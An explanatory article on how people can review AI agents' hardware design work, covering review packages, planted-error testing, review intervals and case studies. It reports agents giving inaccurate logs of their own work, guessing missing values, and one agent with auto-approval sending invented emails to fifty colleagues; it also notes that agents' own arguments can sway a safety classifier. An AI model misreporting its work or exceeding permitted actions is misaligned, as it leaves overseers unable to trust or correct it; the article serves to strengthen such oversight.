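In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once using the ordinary log. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right figure. In another task, the log listed three items added to a shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the log.

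The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a specification that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Tasks took almost nine minutes each with the specification, compared with six and a half with the others. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

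For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the log and linked each one to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original log. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original log | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
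| Average time when the participant found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy, two more correct judgments, came from rejecting fewer right answers. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it shows that a display can make reviewers faster and more confident without helping them find more errors.

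A team choosing a review tool should ask how much it changes the share of errors that reviewers find, and give little weight to time saved or user satisfaction. The redesigned display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's log listed it as complete, even if the log was wrong, and the researchers suspect that these ticks added to the false confidence. In a hardware tool, a tick should appear only when the result comes from an automated check. If the agent's own claim is the only evidence that a requirement has been met, the tool should leave the box empty for the reviewer.

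### What the agent should hand over

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise while the agent works. But watching an agent for days would exceed Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention. A more practical arrangement is for the agent to deliver, at each checkpoint, a short record of how it reached its result.

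| Part of the package | Contents | Example of an error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Changes since the last approval | A comparison of the files, grouped by function, with the reason for each change | The agent replaced a part but kept the components around it |
| Assumptions | Every value or interpretation missing from the specification, with its source, and anything the agent looked for but could not find | A limit comes from the datasheet of a similar part |
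| Failed attempts | What the agent tried and dropped, and the result that made it stop | The final version avoids a failing test without fixing the cause |
| Waived warnings | Each waived violation, the reason and the person who allowed it | One of 30 "harmless" warnings is a real short circuit |
| Test evidence | Results, file versions, the source of the expected values and a list of what nobody tested | The expected values come from the agent's own reading of the requirement |

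Participants in the *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* studies asked for several of these items, including assumptions, missing information and a clear comparison with the previous plan. *The Last Cheap Moment*, Gothelf's article on where to put people in AI workflows, adds the options the agent discarded and its reasons for discarding them. Without these, a reviewer sees one finished design and can only approve it or send everything back.

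Software should produce the comparison and the test results directly from the files, because an agent's account of its work can be wrong, as in the shopping cart case. The agent can write up its assumptions and failed attempts, since these may not be recorded anywhere else. The package should fit on a page or two, with links to the details, because participants found the full logs overwhelming.

A reviewer should look at the circuit first and leave the agent's explanation of why its design is right until last, so that they can form their own opinion before reading the agent's. When Anthropic built its classifier, it removed the agent's messages from the input so that the agent's arguments could not lead it to a bad decision. Including those messages, along with the output of the agent's tools, made the classifier worse at catching actions that users had not authorised. The classifier is a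 language model, but a plausible account also reassured people in the browser studies.

### Running the session

A reviewer needs time to prepare before starting a review. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer returning to a design after a week needs a similar amount of time to reread the requirements and recall the main blocks. This preparation makes up most of the fixed time per review in the calculation of the review interval, and cutting it doesn't save time in practice.

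The reviewer should begin with the requirements and assumptions, because everything later depends on them. The reviewer should then look for faults that would make the product unusable and that no automated check covers. On a board, these include errors in the supply voltages, the pin order of each connector and the position of the mounting holes. On a chip, they include errors in what happens at reset, when a buffer is full and when a signal passes between two clocks. For each possible fault, the reviewer should work out what would look different if the design were wrong, then look for that difference. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, this kind of specific test separated most of the successes from the failures.

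Waivers and changes to the tests come after that. Naming, formatting and the neatness of the drawing can go to software, or wait.

Half an hour of close review followed by a break is a reasonable default. Bainbridge's limit and the 20 minutes in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments both come from people monitoring displays, so neither establishes how long someone can read a schematic well. A full-day review before fabrication should be split into sessions, each on one subject, such as power or connectors. A team that finds its reviewers miss more errors towards the end of a session can shorten the sessions.

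For the few results that matter most, a second person should predict the answer before seeing the agent's. This person receives the requirement, the schematic or interface description and the original datasheets, but not the agent's calculations or simulation results. They write down the value they expect and a margin of error. They then compare their prediction with the agent's result, and somebody has to explain any difference larger than the margin.

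The method also works for behaviour. In the buffer example, the second engineer would read the specification and write down what the outputs should be when a ninth item arrives at the full eight-place buffer. If the engineer expects the buffer to refuse the item and the simulation shows it overwriting the oldest one, either the agent or the engineer has misread the requirement, or the requirement is ambiguous. All the tests could have passed in any of these cases. Predicting everything would mean redoing the design, so a board might need only five to ten predictions, mostly of voltages, currents and pin assignments.

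### A regulator with the wrong resistors

Suppose a board has a microcontroller that needs a 3.3-volt supply, works between 3.0 and 3.6 volts and can be destroyed above 4.0. A regulator provides this supply. Two resistors feed a fraction of the output back to the regulator, which adjusts the output until that fraction equals a fixed internal reference voltage. With *R₁* between the output and the feedback pin, and *R₂* between the feedback pin and ground, the output is

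V_out = V_ref × (1 + R₁/R₂)

The agent first chose a regulator with a reference of 0.6 volts, and resistors of 100 and 22.1 kilohms:

V_out = 0.6 × (1 + 100/22.1) = 3.31 volts

That was correct. Later the regulator went out of stock, and the agent replaced it with one that has the same pins but a 0.8-volt reference, without changing the resistors.

Every rule check still passes, since the connections haven't changed. The agent's simulation also shows 3.31 volts, because its model of the regulator still contains the old reference. A reviewer who starts with the agent's calculation will find the arithmetic correct. Participants in the browser studies often checked this kind of arithmetic but missed an error elsewhere.

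The second engineer has only the schematic and the new regulator's datasheet, and calculates

V_out = 0.8 × (1 + 100/22.1) = 4.42 volts

This is 34% above the intended supply and enough to destroy the microcontroller. To find the right resistor, the engineer rearranges the formula:

R₁/R₂ = 3.3/0.8 − 1 = 3.125

With *R₁* at 100 kilohms, *R₂* should be 32 kilohms. A standard value of 31.6 kilohms gives 3.33 volts. The engineer should also check how far the output can vary. If each resistor can be 1% off and the reference voltage 1.5% off, the output can be anywhere from 3.23 to 3.43 volts, which is safely within the microcontroller's range.

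The package offers two more chances to catch the mistake. The list of changes shows a new regulator with unchanged resistors, and the list of assumptions cites the old datasheet for the 0.6-volt reference. A reviewing tool such as DRCY might also find the mistake if it retrieves the new datasheet. The engineer's calculation takes a couple of minutes, while a respin takes about four weeks.

### Measuring a reviewer's detection rate

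A team can test a human reviewer the same way it tests an AI reviewer, by planting errors in a copy of the design. If an engineer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the engineer's estimated detection rate is 70%.

The same review also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewer found 70% of the planted errors and seven real ones, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the design originally contained about 7/0.7 = 10 real errors, so about three are left.

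Small samples make these figures rough. With 14 of 20 errors found, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. With 56 of 80, the range narrows to 59% to 79%. Few teams could plant 80 errors in one board, but a team could plant three or four in each of many reviews and add up the results. Waiting for natural errors would be slower. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 2% of an agent's results are defective. A random sample of 100 would then contain about two defects, and missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

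The main objection is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. If the reviewer in the example finds 70% of planted errors but only 35% of real ones, the design contained 20 real errors and 13 are left. The concern is well founded, because a team can't reliably judge how hard its planted errors are to find. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants corrected 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another, a difference the researchers had not anticipated from their pilot.

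The best source of realistic errors is the team's own history, especially errors that an earlier review missed. The regulator above would be a good candidate. The team should run the automated checks on the altered copy and discard any planted error that they catch, since a reviewer would never see it. Subtle errors can survive even strong checks. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes 12 defects planted in small programs, all of which still passed formal proof. The team should report the detection rate for each type of error separately, because a reviewer may find nearly all swapped pins and hardly any misread requirements.

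Reviewers who know that a design contains planted errors will probably look harder than usual. It's fairer to tell them that some packages will contain them, without saying which. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. This risk is smaller if the team reveals the planted errors right after each review, so that nobody blames the agent for them. The team must also keep the altered copy away from the release files and let the reviewer approve only the clean version.

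Planted errors might keep reviewers alert, though probably not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most, but it favours planting a few errors in many reviews over planting a large batch once a year.

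### Signs that a review has stopped working

Some review failures show up in ordinary records. If a package contains 40 changes and each takes half a minute to understand, a reviewer who approves it after four minutes, rather than the 20 needed, cannot have covered them all. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. They must have spent part of the extra time making the correction, so a long review isn't proof of a careful one. Counting clicks and keystrokes would also be misleading, because the successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing.

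A long run without rejections is another warning. If 10% of packages contain an error and the reviewer catches 70% of those, they should send back about 7% of all packages. The chance of 40 approvals in a row is then 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5%. Such a run could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped looking for errors, and the team can plant errors to find out which. The reviewer may have stopped for reasons outside their control, such as a queue of other packages.

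Comments that concern only style suggest that the reviewer is reading the design superficially. Gothelf suggests asking whether reviewers can name what they would change and why, and describes those who can't as little more than proofreaders. A team can ask reviewers to add a sentence to each approval stating which serious fault they looked for and what evidence ruled it out. For example, a reviewer who has done the work can write "Checked the 3.3-volt supply against the new datasheet, expected 3.33 volts" in seconds.

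A review may also be what Jarmak calls advisory, meaning that the work can continue despite a rejection. A team can check whether its own reviews are advisory by submitting a harmless test package, having the reviewer reject it and seeing whether the agent carries on.

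## Whether to review more or build and test sooner

Even a good review takes time the team could spend building and testing the product. Some engineers argue that when builds are cheap, the team should skip most reviews and find errors by testing prototypes. Others reply that unreviewed agents produce errors faster than anyone can find them, and that some failures cannot be repaired.

### The case for each side

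Reviewers look for errors they can imagine, but a prototype can fail in ways that nobody predicted. A supply voltage may dip whenever the radio transmits, or a hot chip may disturb the sensor next to it. A prototype can also show that the specification was wrong, for example when customers can't find the power button. Reviewers also miss many errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed.

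However, a prototype reveals a fault only if someone creates the conditions that trigger it. If a design flaw makes one board in a hundred fail, a batch of ten prototypes has a 90% chance of containing no failures. One fault can also hide others. The regulator that supplied 4.42 volts in the earlier example would destroy the microcontroller, and the engineers would learn little about the rest of the circuit until the next build.

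In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes a software team at Google Cloud that started working with agents and found that the ratio of bugs to code stayed constant as development sped up. This is one team's impression, without measurements. If it holds for hardware, a company that produces ten times as many designs with the same number of reviewers has ten times as many errors for them to find.

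### How review limits speed

Suppose one round of a board project takes ten weeks: four for design, two for review and four for making and testing the board. Review takes 20% of the cycle. If everything else became instant, a round would still take two weeks, so the cycle can become at most five times faster. In general, if review takes a share *f* of the cycle and everything else becomes *s* times faster,

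speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As *s* grows, the speed-up approaches 1/*f*. The limit is 20 if review takes 5% of the cycle and 2.5 if it takes 40%. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same argument in 1967 about programs that can run only partly in parallel.

But agents don't speed up the factory. If they make design ten times faster, the round takes 0.4 + 2 + 4 = 6.4 weeks and is only 1.6 times faster than before. Review then takes 31% of the round instead of 20%, although the reviewers are no slower. Making and testing the board still takes twice as long as the review.

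### Designs waiting for a reviewer

These figures assume that a reviewer is free when the design is ready. If several agents share one reviewer, their designs have to queue. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a design's arrival to the end of its review is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where *μ* is the number of designs the reviewer can handle per week and *λ* is the number that arrive. The table shows the result for a reviewer who can handle five.

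| Designs arriving per week | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time per design | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% | 0.4 weeks | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 week | 4 |
| 4.5 | 90% | 2 weeks | 9 |
| 4.75 | 95% | 4 weeks | 19 |
| 5 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 4 designs a week to 4.75 is a 19% increase, but it quadruples the delay. The review itself still takes a fifth of a week on average, and the rest of the delay is waiting.

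The model assumes that designs arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that one reviewer takes them in order of arrival. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The results are averages over a long period. Real reviews are probably more regular. If every review took exactly one day of a five-day week, the average time from submission to the end of review at 4.75 designs a week would be 2.1 weeks instead of 4. The queue also stays shorter if each agent stops until someone approves its design, because a stopped agent submits nothing new, but agents then sit idle while they wait.

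Rejected designs add to the load because they have to be reviewed again. If four new designs arrive each week and one review in five ends in a rejection, the reviewer must do five reviews a week and has no spare capacity. Agents should therefore run every automated check before they submit a design. A second reviewer helps even more. Two reviewers sharing a queue of 4.75 designs a week would return each one in 1.3 working days on average, although each would be free for about half the week.

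### When skipping a review saves time

Skipping the review takes two weeks off each round, but more boards will fail. If the team has to repeat every failed round, and each round has the same chance of success, then

average time to a working board = time per round / chance that the board works

With agents doing the design, a round takes 6.4 weeks with review and 4.4 weeks without it. Suppose 60% of reviewed boards work, so a team that reviews needs 10.7 weeks on average to get a working board. If 45% of unreviewed boards work, a team that skips review needs 9.8 weeks, about six days less, but pays for more builds. At the $12,000 for prototypes in EMA's example, the extra builds cost $6,700 on average. If only 35% of unreviewed boards work, the time without review rises to 12.6 weeks, and review is faster. The two approaches take equally long when 41% of unreviewed boards work.

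For a chip, a round might take 12 weeks of design, two of review and 26 in the factory. Skipping the review shortens the round from 40 weeks to 38. If the chance of success with review is 60%, skipping it saves time overall only if the chance without review is more than 57%. A failed chip also costs far more than a failed board.

The formula somewhat understates the value of building early because it leaves out that a failed build teaches the team something and makes the next one more likely to work. But it also assumes that testing reveals every fault, which overstates that value.

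A board team can often avoid choosing between more review and an earlier build by ordering prototypes immediately and reviewing the design while the factory makes them. If the review finds nothing, the team saves two weeks. If it finds a serious error, the team loses the price of the prototypes, but the corrected board arrives no later than it would have if the review had come first.

### A computer that worked on its first boot

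One of the best-documented arguments for building sooner comes from Quilter, which sells AI software for board layout. Quilter's *Project Speedrun* describes a Linux computer with 843 parts on two boards, a small module with the processor and memory and a baseboard with the connectors. Professional designers had quoted 428 hours for the layout. Quilter reports 38.5 hours of human work, about an eleventh of the quote, and the finished computer started on the first attempt.

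The circuit came from a schematic that the chipmaker NXP had already published. Quilter kept it so that it could trace any failure to the layout, according to its *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025). The main change was to leave out a Wi-Fi module that was out of stock. Quilter's software therefore never had to interpret a requirement or choose an architecture, so the project provides little evidence about errors in those tasks.

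People also did a good deal of work before and during the automated layout. They converted NXP's files to another format, fixed the positions of the connectors, assigned each group of parts to a region of the baseboard and marked the signals that needed special treatment. According to Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), they copied the placement of the module's parts from NXP's design and routed some of the most delicate connections by hand. They ran the software on the module every night and improved it between runs. Early runs completed only 60% to 70% of the connections. The final runs took 27 hours for the baseboard and 15 for the module, and engineers chose which layouts to build.

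The 38.5 hours include none of this work. Quilter's *Download Project Speedrun Design Files* calls the figure "end-to-end", but the detailed articles count only the cleanup after the software had finished, 12 hours for the baseboard and 26.5 for the module. The 428 hours are a contractor's quote for work that nobody did. The quote may include a margin for surprises, and the designers may not have assumed that they could copy NXP's placement. A human designer would have needed much of the same preparation, so that time should be added to both totals. If it took 40 hours, the ratio would be 468 to 78.5, or about six to one. That is still a large saving, though the work on the software itself would have to be spread over many later projects.

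During the cleanup, engineers corrected a timing error in the tracks to the memory. Signals on these tracks have to arrive almost together, so the software had adjusted the tracks' lengths. Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) says that the software ignored the delay in vias, the plated holes that carry signals between layers. When engineers included this delay, they found that several tracks missed their targets and adjusted them by hand, although the layout had already passed its design-rule check. A prototype might not have exposed the mistake, because memory controllers can compensate for small imperfections, as Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) notes. The boards could have started normally with less margin than intended.

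The engineers first tested the new baseboards with a working NXP module, so that a failure would have been easier to locate. Several units then ran a camera, a display and a network connection at the same time. Quilter lists further tests that a product would need, including radio interference, temperature and long-term reliability.

Quilter concludes that teams can move from quarterly layout cycles to weekly ones, but manufacturing time makes this difficult. The baseboard took three days to fabricate and three to assemble on the standard schedule, and the module took longer. A single respin could also cancel most of the savings. At $100 an hour, the 389.5 hours that Quilter says it saved are worth about $39,000, only slightly more than the $36,000 for prototypes and engineering time in EMA's example of a respin.

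### NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions

NASA similarly tried to trade review for speed in the 1990s. Daniel Goldin, who became its administrator in 1992, wanted many small missions instead of a few large ones, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". In his 2001 book *Faster, Better, Cheaper*, the space historian Howard McCurdy counted 16 such missions. Ten succeeded and six failed, four of them in 1999.

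This record looks better by total cost than by the effect of each failure. Dan Ward, a US Air Force officer, argued in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* (2010) that all 16 missions together cost less than Cassini, a single large conventional probe to Saturn. At that price, ten successes look like a good bargain. But each spacecraft was the only one of its kind, so every failure ended a whole scientific team's work.

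A review or a repeated test could have caught several of the errors. Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low and was lost because ground software reported thruster impulse in pound-force seconds, while the navigators expected newton seconds. As a result, they underestimated the effect of the thrusters by a factor of about 4.5. The interface document specified metric units, so an engineer could have found the mistake by comparing one output with a hand calculation.

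Mars Polar Lander probably shut off its engines too early because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a touchdown. Engineers had tested the unfolding, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, so the false signal did not appear. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. The lander also sent no data during its descent, so investigators could identify only a probable cause, and the programme learned far less from the failure than it could have.

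The loss of WIRE, an infrared telescope, is the case closest to chip design. When its control electronics powered up, an FPGA briefly produced the wrong outputs and released the telescope's cover too early. The frozen hydrogen that cooled the instrument then boiled away. The lessons NASA drew included the need for detailed, independent peer reviews and for tests of how such circuits behave just after power-on.

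An independent team that investigated the Mars programme in 2000 concluded that the two lost missions had also been underfunded by at least 30%. David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation compared small missions and found that failures tended to occur when the budget was small or the schedule short for the spacecraft's complexity. His comparison of past projects can't prove the cause, but it fits the two Mars losses. Good opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months, so a failed mission there meant a much longer wait than a chip respin.

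### What made SpaceX's failures affordable

SpaceX is the usual example in favor of building and testing sooner. Its first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times between 2006 and 2008. On the third flight, a little thrust remained after the first stage's engine shut down, and the stage bumped into the one above it just after they separated. The thrust was too weak to show up in tests on the ground, where air pressure masked it. SpaceX lengthened the delay before separation and reached orbit eight weeks later.

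This is about the strongest case for building sooner. A flight revealed an effect that ground tests had missed, the rocket sent back enough data to identify it, the correction was simple and another rocket was nearly ready. But Elon Musk, the company's founder, has said that it had no money for another attempt if the fourth launch failed. If the third flight had revealed a fault that took a year to correct, the same approach might have ended the company.

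SpaceX later found a cheaper way to run tests that might fail. It tried to land the first stage of a Falcon 9 after the stage had done its work for a paying customer. Other companies threw such stages away, so a crash cost SpaceX little beyond the landing equipment. It lost several stages before the first successful landing in December 2015.

The approach worked less well when a test put something valuable at risk. In September 2016, a Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad during preparations for an engine test, with a customer's satellite on top. Afterwards, SpaceX ran most of these tests before attaching the satellite. A hardware team can similarly power up a new supply circuit with a cheap dummy load before connecting an expensive processor.

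Even uncrewed test flights can lead to more review, because a company willing to lose its own rocket can't accept a risk on behalf of the people nearby. The first full flight of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, ended in an explosion in April 2023 and damaged the launch site. The FAA, which also licenses US rocket launches, closed the investigation with a list of 63 corrective actions, and the second flight took place seven months after the first.

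A failed prototype board is usually like a failed Falcon 9 landing, because the team knew it might fail, can afford another attempt and can examine what went wrong. A chip is more like an early Falcon 1 launch if a start-up has money for only one tape-out, and more like a mission to Mars if the company would lose its only customer by missing a delivery date.

### How OpenAI used AI to design Jalapeño

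Jalapeño, which reached tape-out in nine months, is the most prominent case of AI speeding up chip development. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its models accelerated "parts of" the design and optimisation. It also credited Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon and the close cooperation between software and hardware engineers. OpenAI did not estimate in the announcement how much of the speed came from AI.

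The nine-month figure also depends on when one starts counting. At the Hot Chips conference, OpenAI's engineers counted from the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), but the architecture dates from late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, put the time from hiring the first team members to tape-out at about 16 months. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of AI in chip design, gives 18 to 24 months as the usual cycle. Jalapeño took either about half the usual time or slightly less than usual, depending on where that cycle begins.

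In its August account, *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI says that AI explored possible implementations, shortened the design and verification loops and optimised the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's figure of a 10% reduction in the area of the matrix multiplication unit. The team kept making major changes to the RTL until the day of the freeze.

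In a podcast from OpenAI (2025), its president Greg Brockman said that the company's experts usually looked at the models' optimisations later. They tended to recognise ideas that were already on their own lists but would have taken them another month to reach. As one deadline with Broadcom approached, the team decided to "just keep going" with the models and examine the optimisations afterwards.

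This apparent decision to skip review may have been reasonable. The behaviour of an arithmetic circuit has an exact definition, so software can prove that a smaller version gives the same results as the original. A person who reads the circuit later may learn how it works but is unlikely to add much to such a proof. Skipping review would be far riskier for a block with an ambiguous requirement. OpenAI has not said which checks the optimised circuits passed before anyone read them. Huxiu reports that the final sign-off used the standard chip-design tools. In their announcements, the companies do not say who approved the tape-out or what that person had to see first.

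The first chips work in the laboratory, which is good evidence that the process let no fatal error through. But Shan and colleagues report that a second version, with about 25% better performance per watt, was already in the factory in August. OpenAI could therefore treat the first version partly as a test, and it had the money to do so. A company that can pay for only one tape-out should not conclude from Jalapeño that it can make major changes up to the last day.

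### Reviewing the output or improving the system

Software teams have had this argument for longer, because their agents already produce more code than people can read. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, distinguishes people "in the loop", who inspect each piece of code and correct it, from people "on the loop", who respond to unsatisfactory code by improving the system that produced it, so that the agent does better next time. He calls this system the harness, and it includes the specifications, the automated checks and the instructions that guide the agent.

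Morris argues for the second approach because people who inspect every line become a bottleneck. Boonstra's experience supports him. The team had to split one enormous software change into parts that depended on each other. Some were approved while others waited for a reviewer in another time zone, and by the end of the week nobody could test the whole change. Developers also began to approve small requests by reflex. The team responded by making tests compulsory, letting approvals take effect only if the tests passed, and having an AI write a guide to the risks of each change. Reviewers stopped commenting on style and concentrated on architecture.

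The same article gives a good reason not to remove people altogether. An agent with automatic approval switched on clicked a button it had just created, connected to an outdated email agent and sent invented messages to fifty colleagues. Boonstra's remedy was a system that checks permissions before every action. This improves the harness, but it works like a gate, because an email can't be taken back and so has to be checked before it is sent.

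Much of Morris's argument also applies before fabrication. If a reviewer finds that an agent ignored a speed limit missing from its specification, as happened with VerCore, adding the limit to the template for all later designs is more useful than correcting that one design. Quilter did something similar with the via delays. In an article on the cleanup, Quilter says that it logged the engineers' corrections and added them to the software's rules, and that preliminary tests showed a further 20% to 30% reduction in cleanup time.

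Feedback from finished products carries over less well to hardware. Morris wants agents to improve the harness with data from software in use, which a team can collect within hours of a release. A chip team that waits six months for the factory gets such data at most twice a year. Huxiu notes that even before fabrication, a change that looks better in an early step can turn out worse after layout, and finding out can take days. A hardware harness therefore has to rely mainly on simulations and other models of the product. If one of these models is wrong, every design that depends on it can have the same error, so a change to the harness deserves closer review than a change to a single block.

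A better harness also comes too late for a design that is ready to go to the factory. That design still contains whatever errors the old harness missed, and for a chip or an expensive board, an engineer has to look for them before the order goes out.

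## Deciding when to loosen or tighten the checks

At the start of a project, a team has to guess how often its agent makes mistakes and how many of them its reviewers catch. After a few months, the team can replace those guesses with its own records and adjust its checkpoints.

### The records to keep

| Record | How to count it | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | Errors found at each review, divided by the steps since the last one | The review interval |
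| Escapes by stage | For each error, the stage that introduced it, the checks it passed and the stage that found it | Which check to strengthen |
| Review hours | Preparation and reading time, counted separately | The review interval, and when to add a reviewer |
| Rework | Agent time and engineer time spent redoing spoiled steps | Whether the interval is too long |
| Errors that reached fabrication | Every fault that appears on the bench or in customers' hands, with its cost | Whether the gates work |

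Each entry also needs the model and tool versions, the manufacturing process and the type of design, so the team can later tell which entries still apply. The team must also log reviews that found no errors, because otherwise nobody will know whether four errors came from 200 steps or 20,000.

Suppose 60 errors got past a board team's automated checks in a year. Scheduled reviews caught 40 of the 60 (67%), and the design freeze review caught 12 of the remaining 20 (60%). Engineers found six more on the bench, and customers found two. These catch rates are too high because they leave out errors that nobody has found yet. If customers report four more next year, the rate for the freeze review falls to 50%. When calculating a review's catch rate, the team should exclude any error introduced by a later change, since the review could not have caught it.

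It also helps to record the cause of each escape. Foster, writing for Siemens, reports that logic errors are still a major contributor to chip respins, but that firmware, security, power, clocking and timing contribute too. A team that counts only logic errors might believe its escapes are falling when power supply errors have replaced the logic errors.

### What a clean record proves

An agent that has finished 20 blocks without an error looks reliable, but 20 is a small number. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

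(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well for 30 or more trials but gives too high a figure when there are only a few.

| Clean trials in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A team needs about 300 clean runs to support a failure rate below 1%. Five clean tape-outs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, though the real rate could be far lower. At 45%, one team in twenty would still see its agent's first five chips succeed.

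Five clean tape-outs would still be an impressive record. A team with the 5% rate of first-silicon success reported in the latest industry survey would get five in a row about once in three million attempts. The record would show that the team is much better than the average respondent, but it would take far more evidence to show that its next chip is safe to release without a review.

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs. A team with one failure in its first 300 runs needs about 475 runs in total, with no further failures, to support a failure rate below 1%.

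### Learning from earlier checks

A company that tapes out two chips a year would need 150 years to collect 300 tape-outs, but its agents might finish 300 blocks in a few months. The team therefore has to learn mostly from earlier, more frequent checks and work out from them what is likely to reach the factory:

expected respin errors = errors that pass the automated checks × share that scheduled reviews miss × share that the gate review misses × share serious enough to force a respin

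Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps to design a board and makes an error it doesn't notice in 1% of them. Scheduled reviews miss 30% of these ten errors, the gate review misses half of those that remain, and one error in ten is serious enough to force a respin. The expected number of serious errors that get through is 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which gives about a 14% chance of a respin. The team can estimate the error rate from its reviews, the two miss rates from planted errors, and the share of serious errors from errors that got past earlier reviews, without waiting for boards to be manufactured.

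This estimate assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work to come. Three hundred slightly different versions of one memory controller are closer to one trial than to 300. The estimate also assumes that the checks find every faulty block. If reviewers find 70% of them, 300 clean reviews support a failure rate below 1.4% rather than 1%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the errors found early resemble those that reach the factory. Suppose that in the example, no reviewer can detect one of the ten errors, perhaps because it comes from a misread requirement, but the reviewers catch the other nine at the same rates as before. The chance of a respin rises from 14% to 21%. If half of these undetectable errors are serious enough to force a respin, the chance rises to 47%, although the reviewers' records would look nearly the same.

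The company can test the estimate against the few products it fabricates. If the team expected 14% of its boards to need a respin and five of the first ten do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a result this bad less than 1% of the time. The team should look for a type of error that its early checks cannot detect.

### When to lengthen the interval

In the earlier example, the agent made undetected errors in 1% of its steps and the team reviewed its work every 22 steps. To double the interval to 44, the team needs evidence that the rate has fallen to about 0.25%, such as three errors in 1,200 steps.

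An error rate estimated from only three errors is uncertain, and its 95% upper bound is about 0.65%. But even at that rate, reviewing every 44 steps would create less than 10% more overhead than reviewing at the best interval. If the agent can redo the work, the team can therefore use its best estimate and adjust the interval later if necessary.

Dropping a gate requires much stronger evidence. In the earlier calculation, having two engineers review a board for a day was worth the cost if the chance of a remaining error was above about 11%. To show that the chance is lower, a team needs 27 boards in a row to reach the gate without an error that would force a respin. A board that works only because the gate review caught such an error doesn't count. For the chip, the threshold was about one in 3,000, so the team would need more than 9,000 clean tape-outs. No company will have that record,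 so the gate before a tape-out should stay.

Jarmak recommends a similar arrangement for coding agents. A team widens an agent's authority one step at a time within each class of actions, and some actions always need approval. Evidence from one class doesn't count towards another, so correctly renaming 5,000 signals wouldn't help an agent qualify to choose a power supply.

### Levels of automation

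A team can also loosen its checks by letting the agent do more before a person approves its work. In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT described ten levels of automation. They range from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything, including whether to tell the person. The middle levels are the most relevant to an agent.

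| Level | Division of work | Example: replacing an out-of-stock regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The computer suggests an action, which the person can ignore | The agent recommends a part and the engineer chooses one |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The agent replaces the part after the engineer agrees |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person stops it in time | The agent replaces the part the next morning unless the engineer objects |
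| 7 | The computer acts and then reports what it did | The agent lists the new part at the next checkpoint |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports only if the person asks | The engineer learns of the new part only by asking about it |

A gate is level 5, where the agent waits for approval, so nothing happens while the engineer is on holiday. At level 6, the agent proceeds if the engineer doesn't respond, which makes this level unsuitable for anything the team can't undo. The steps between two scheduled checkpoints are usually level 7.

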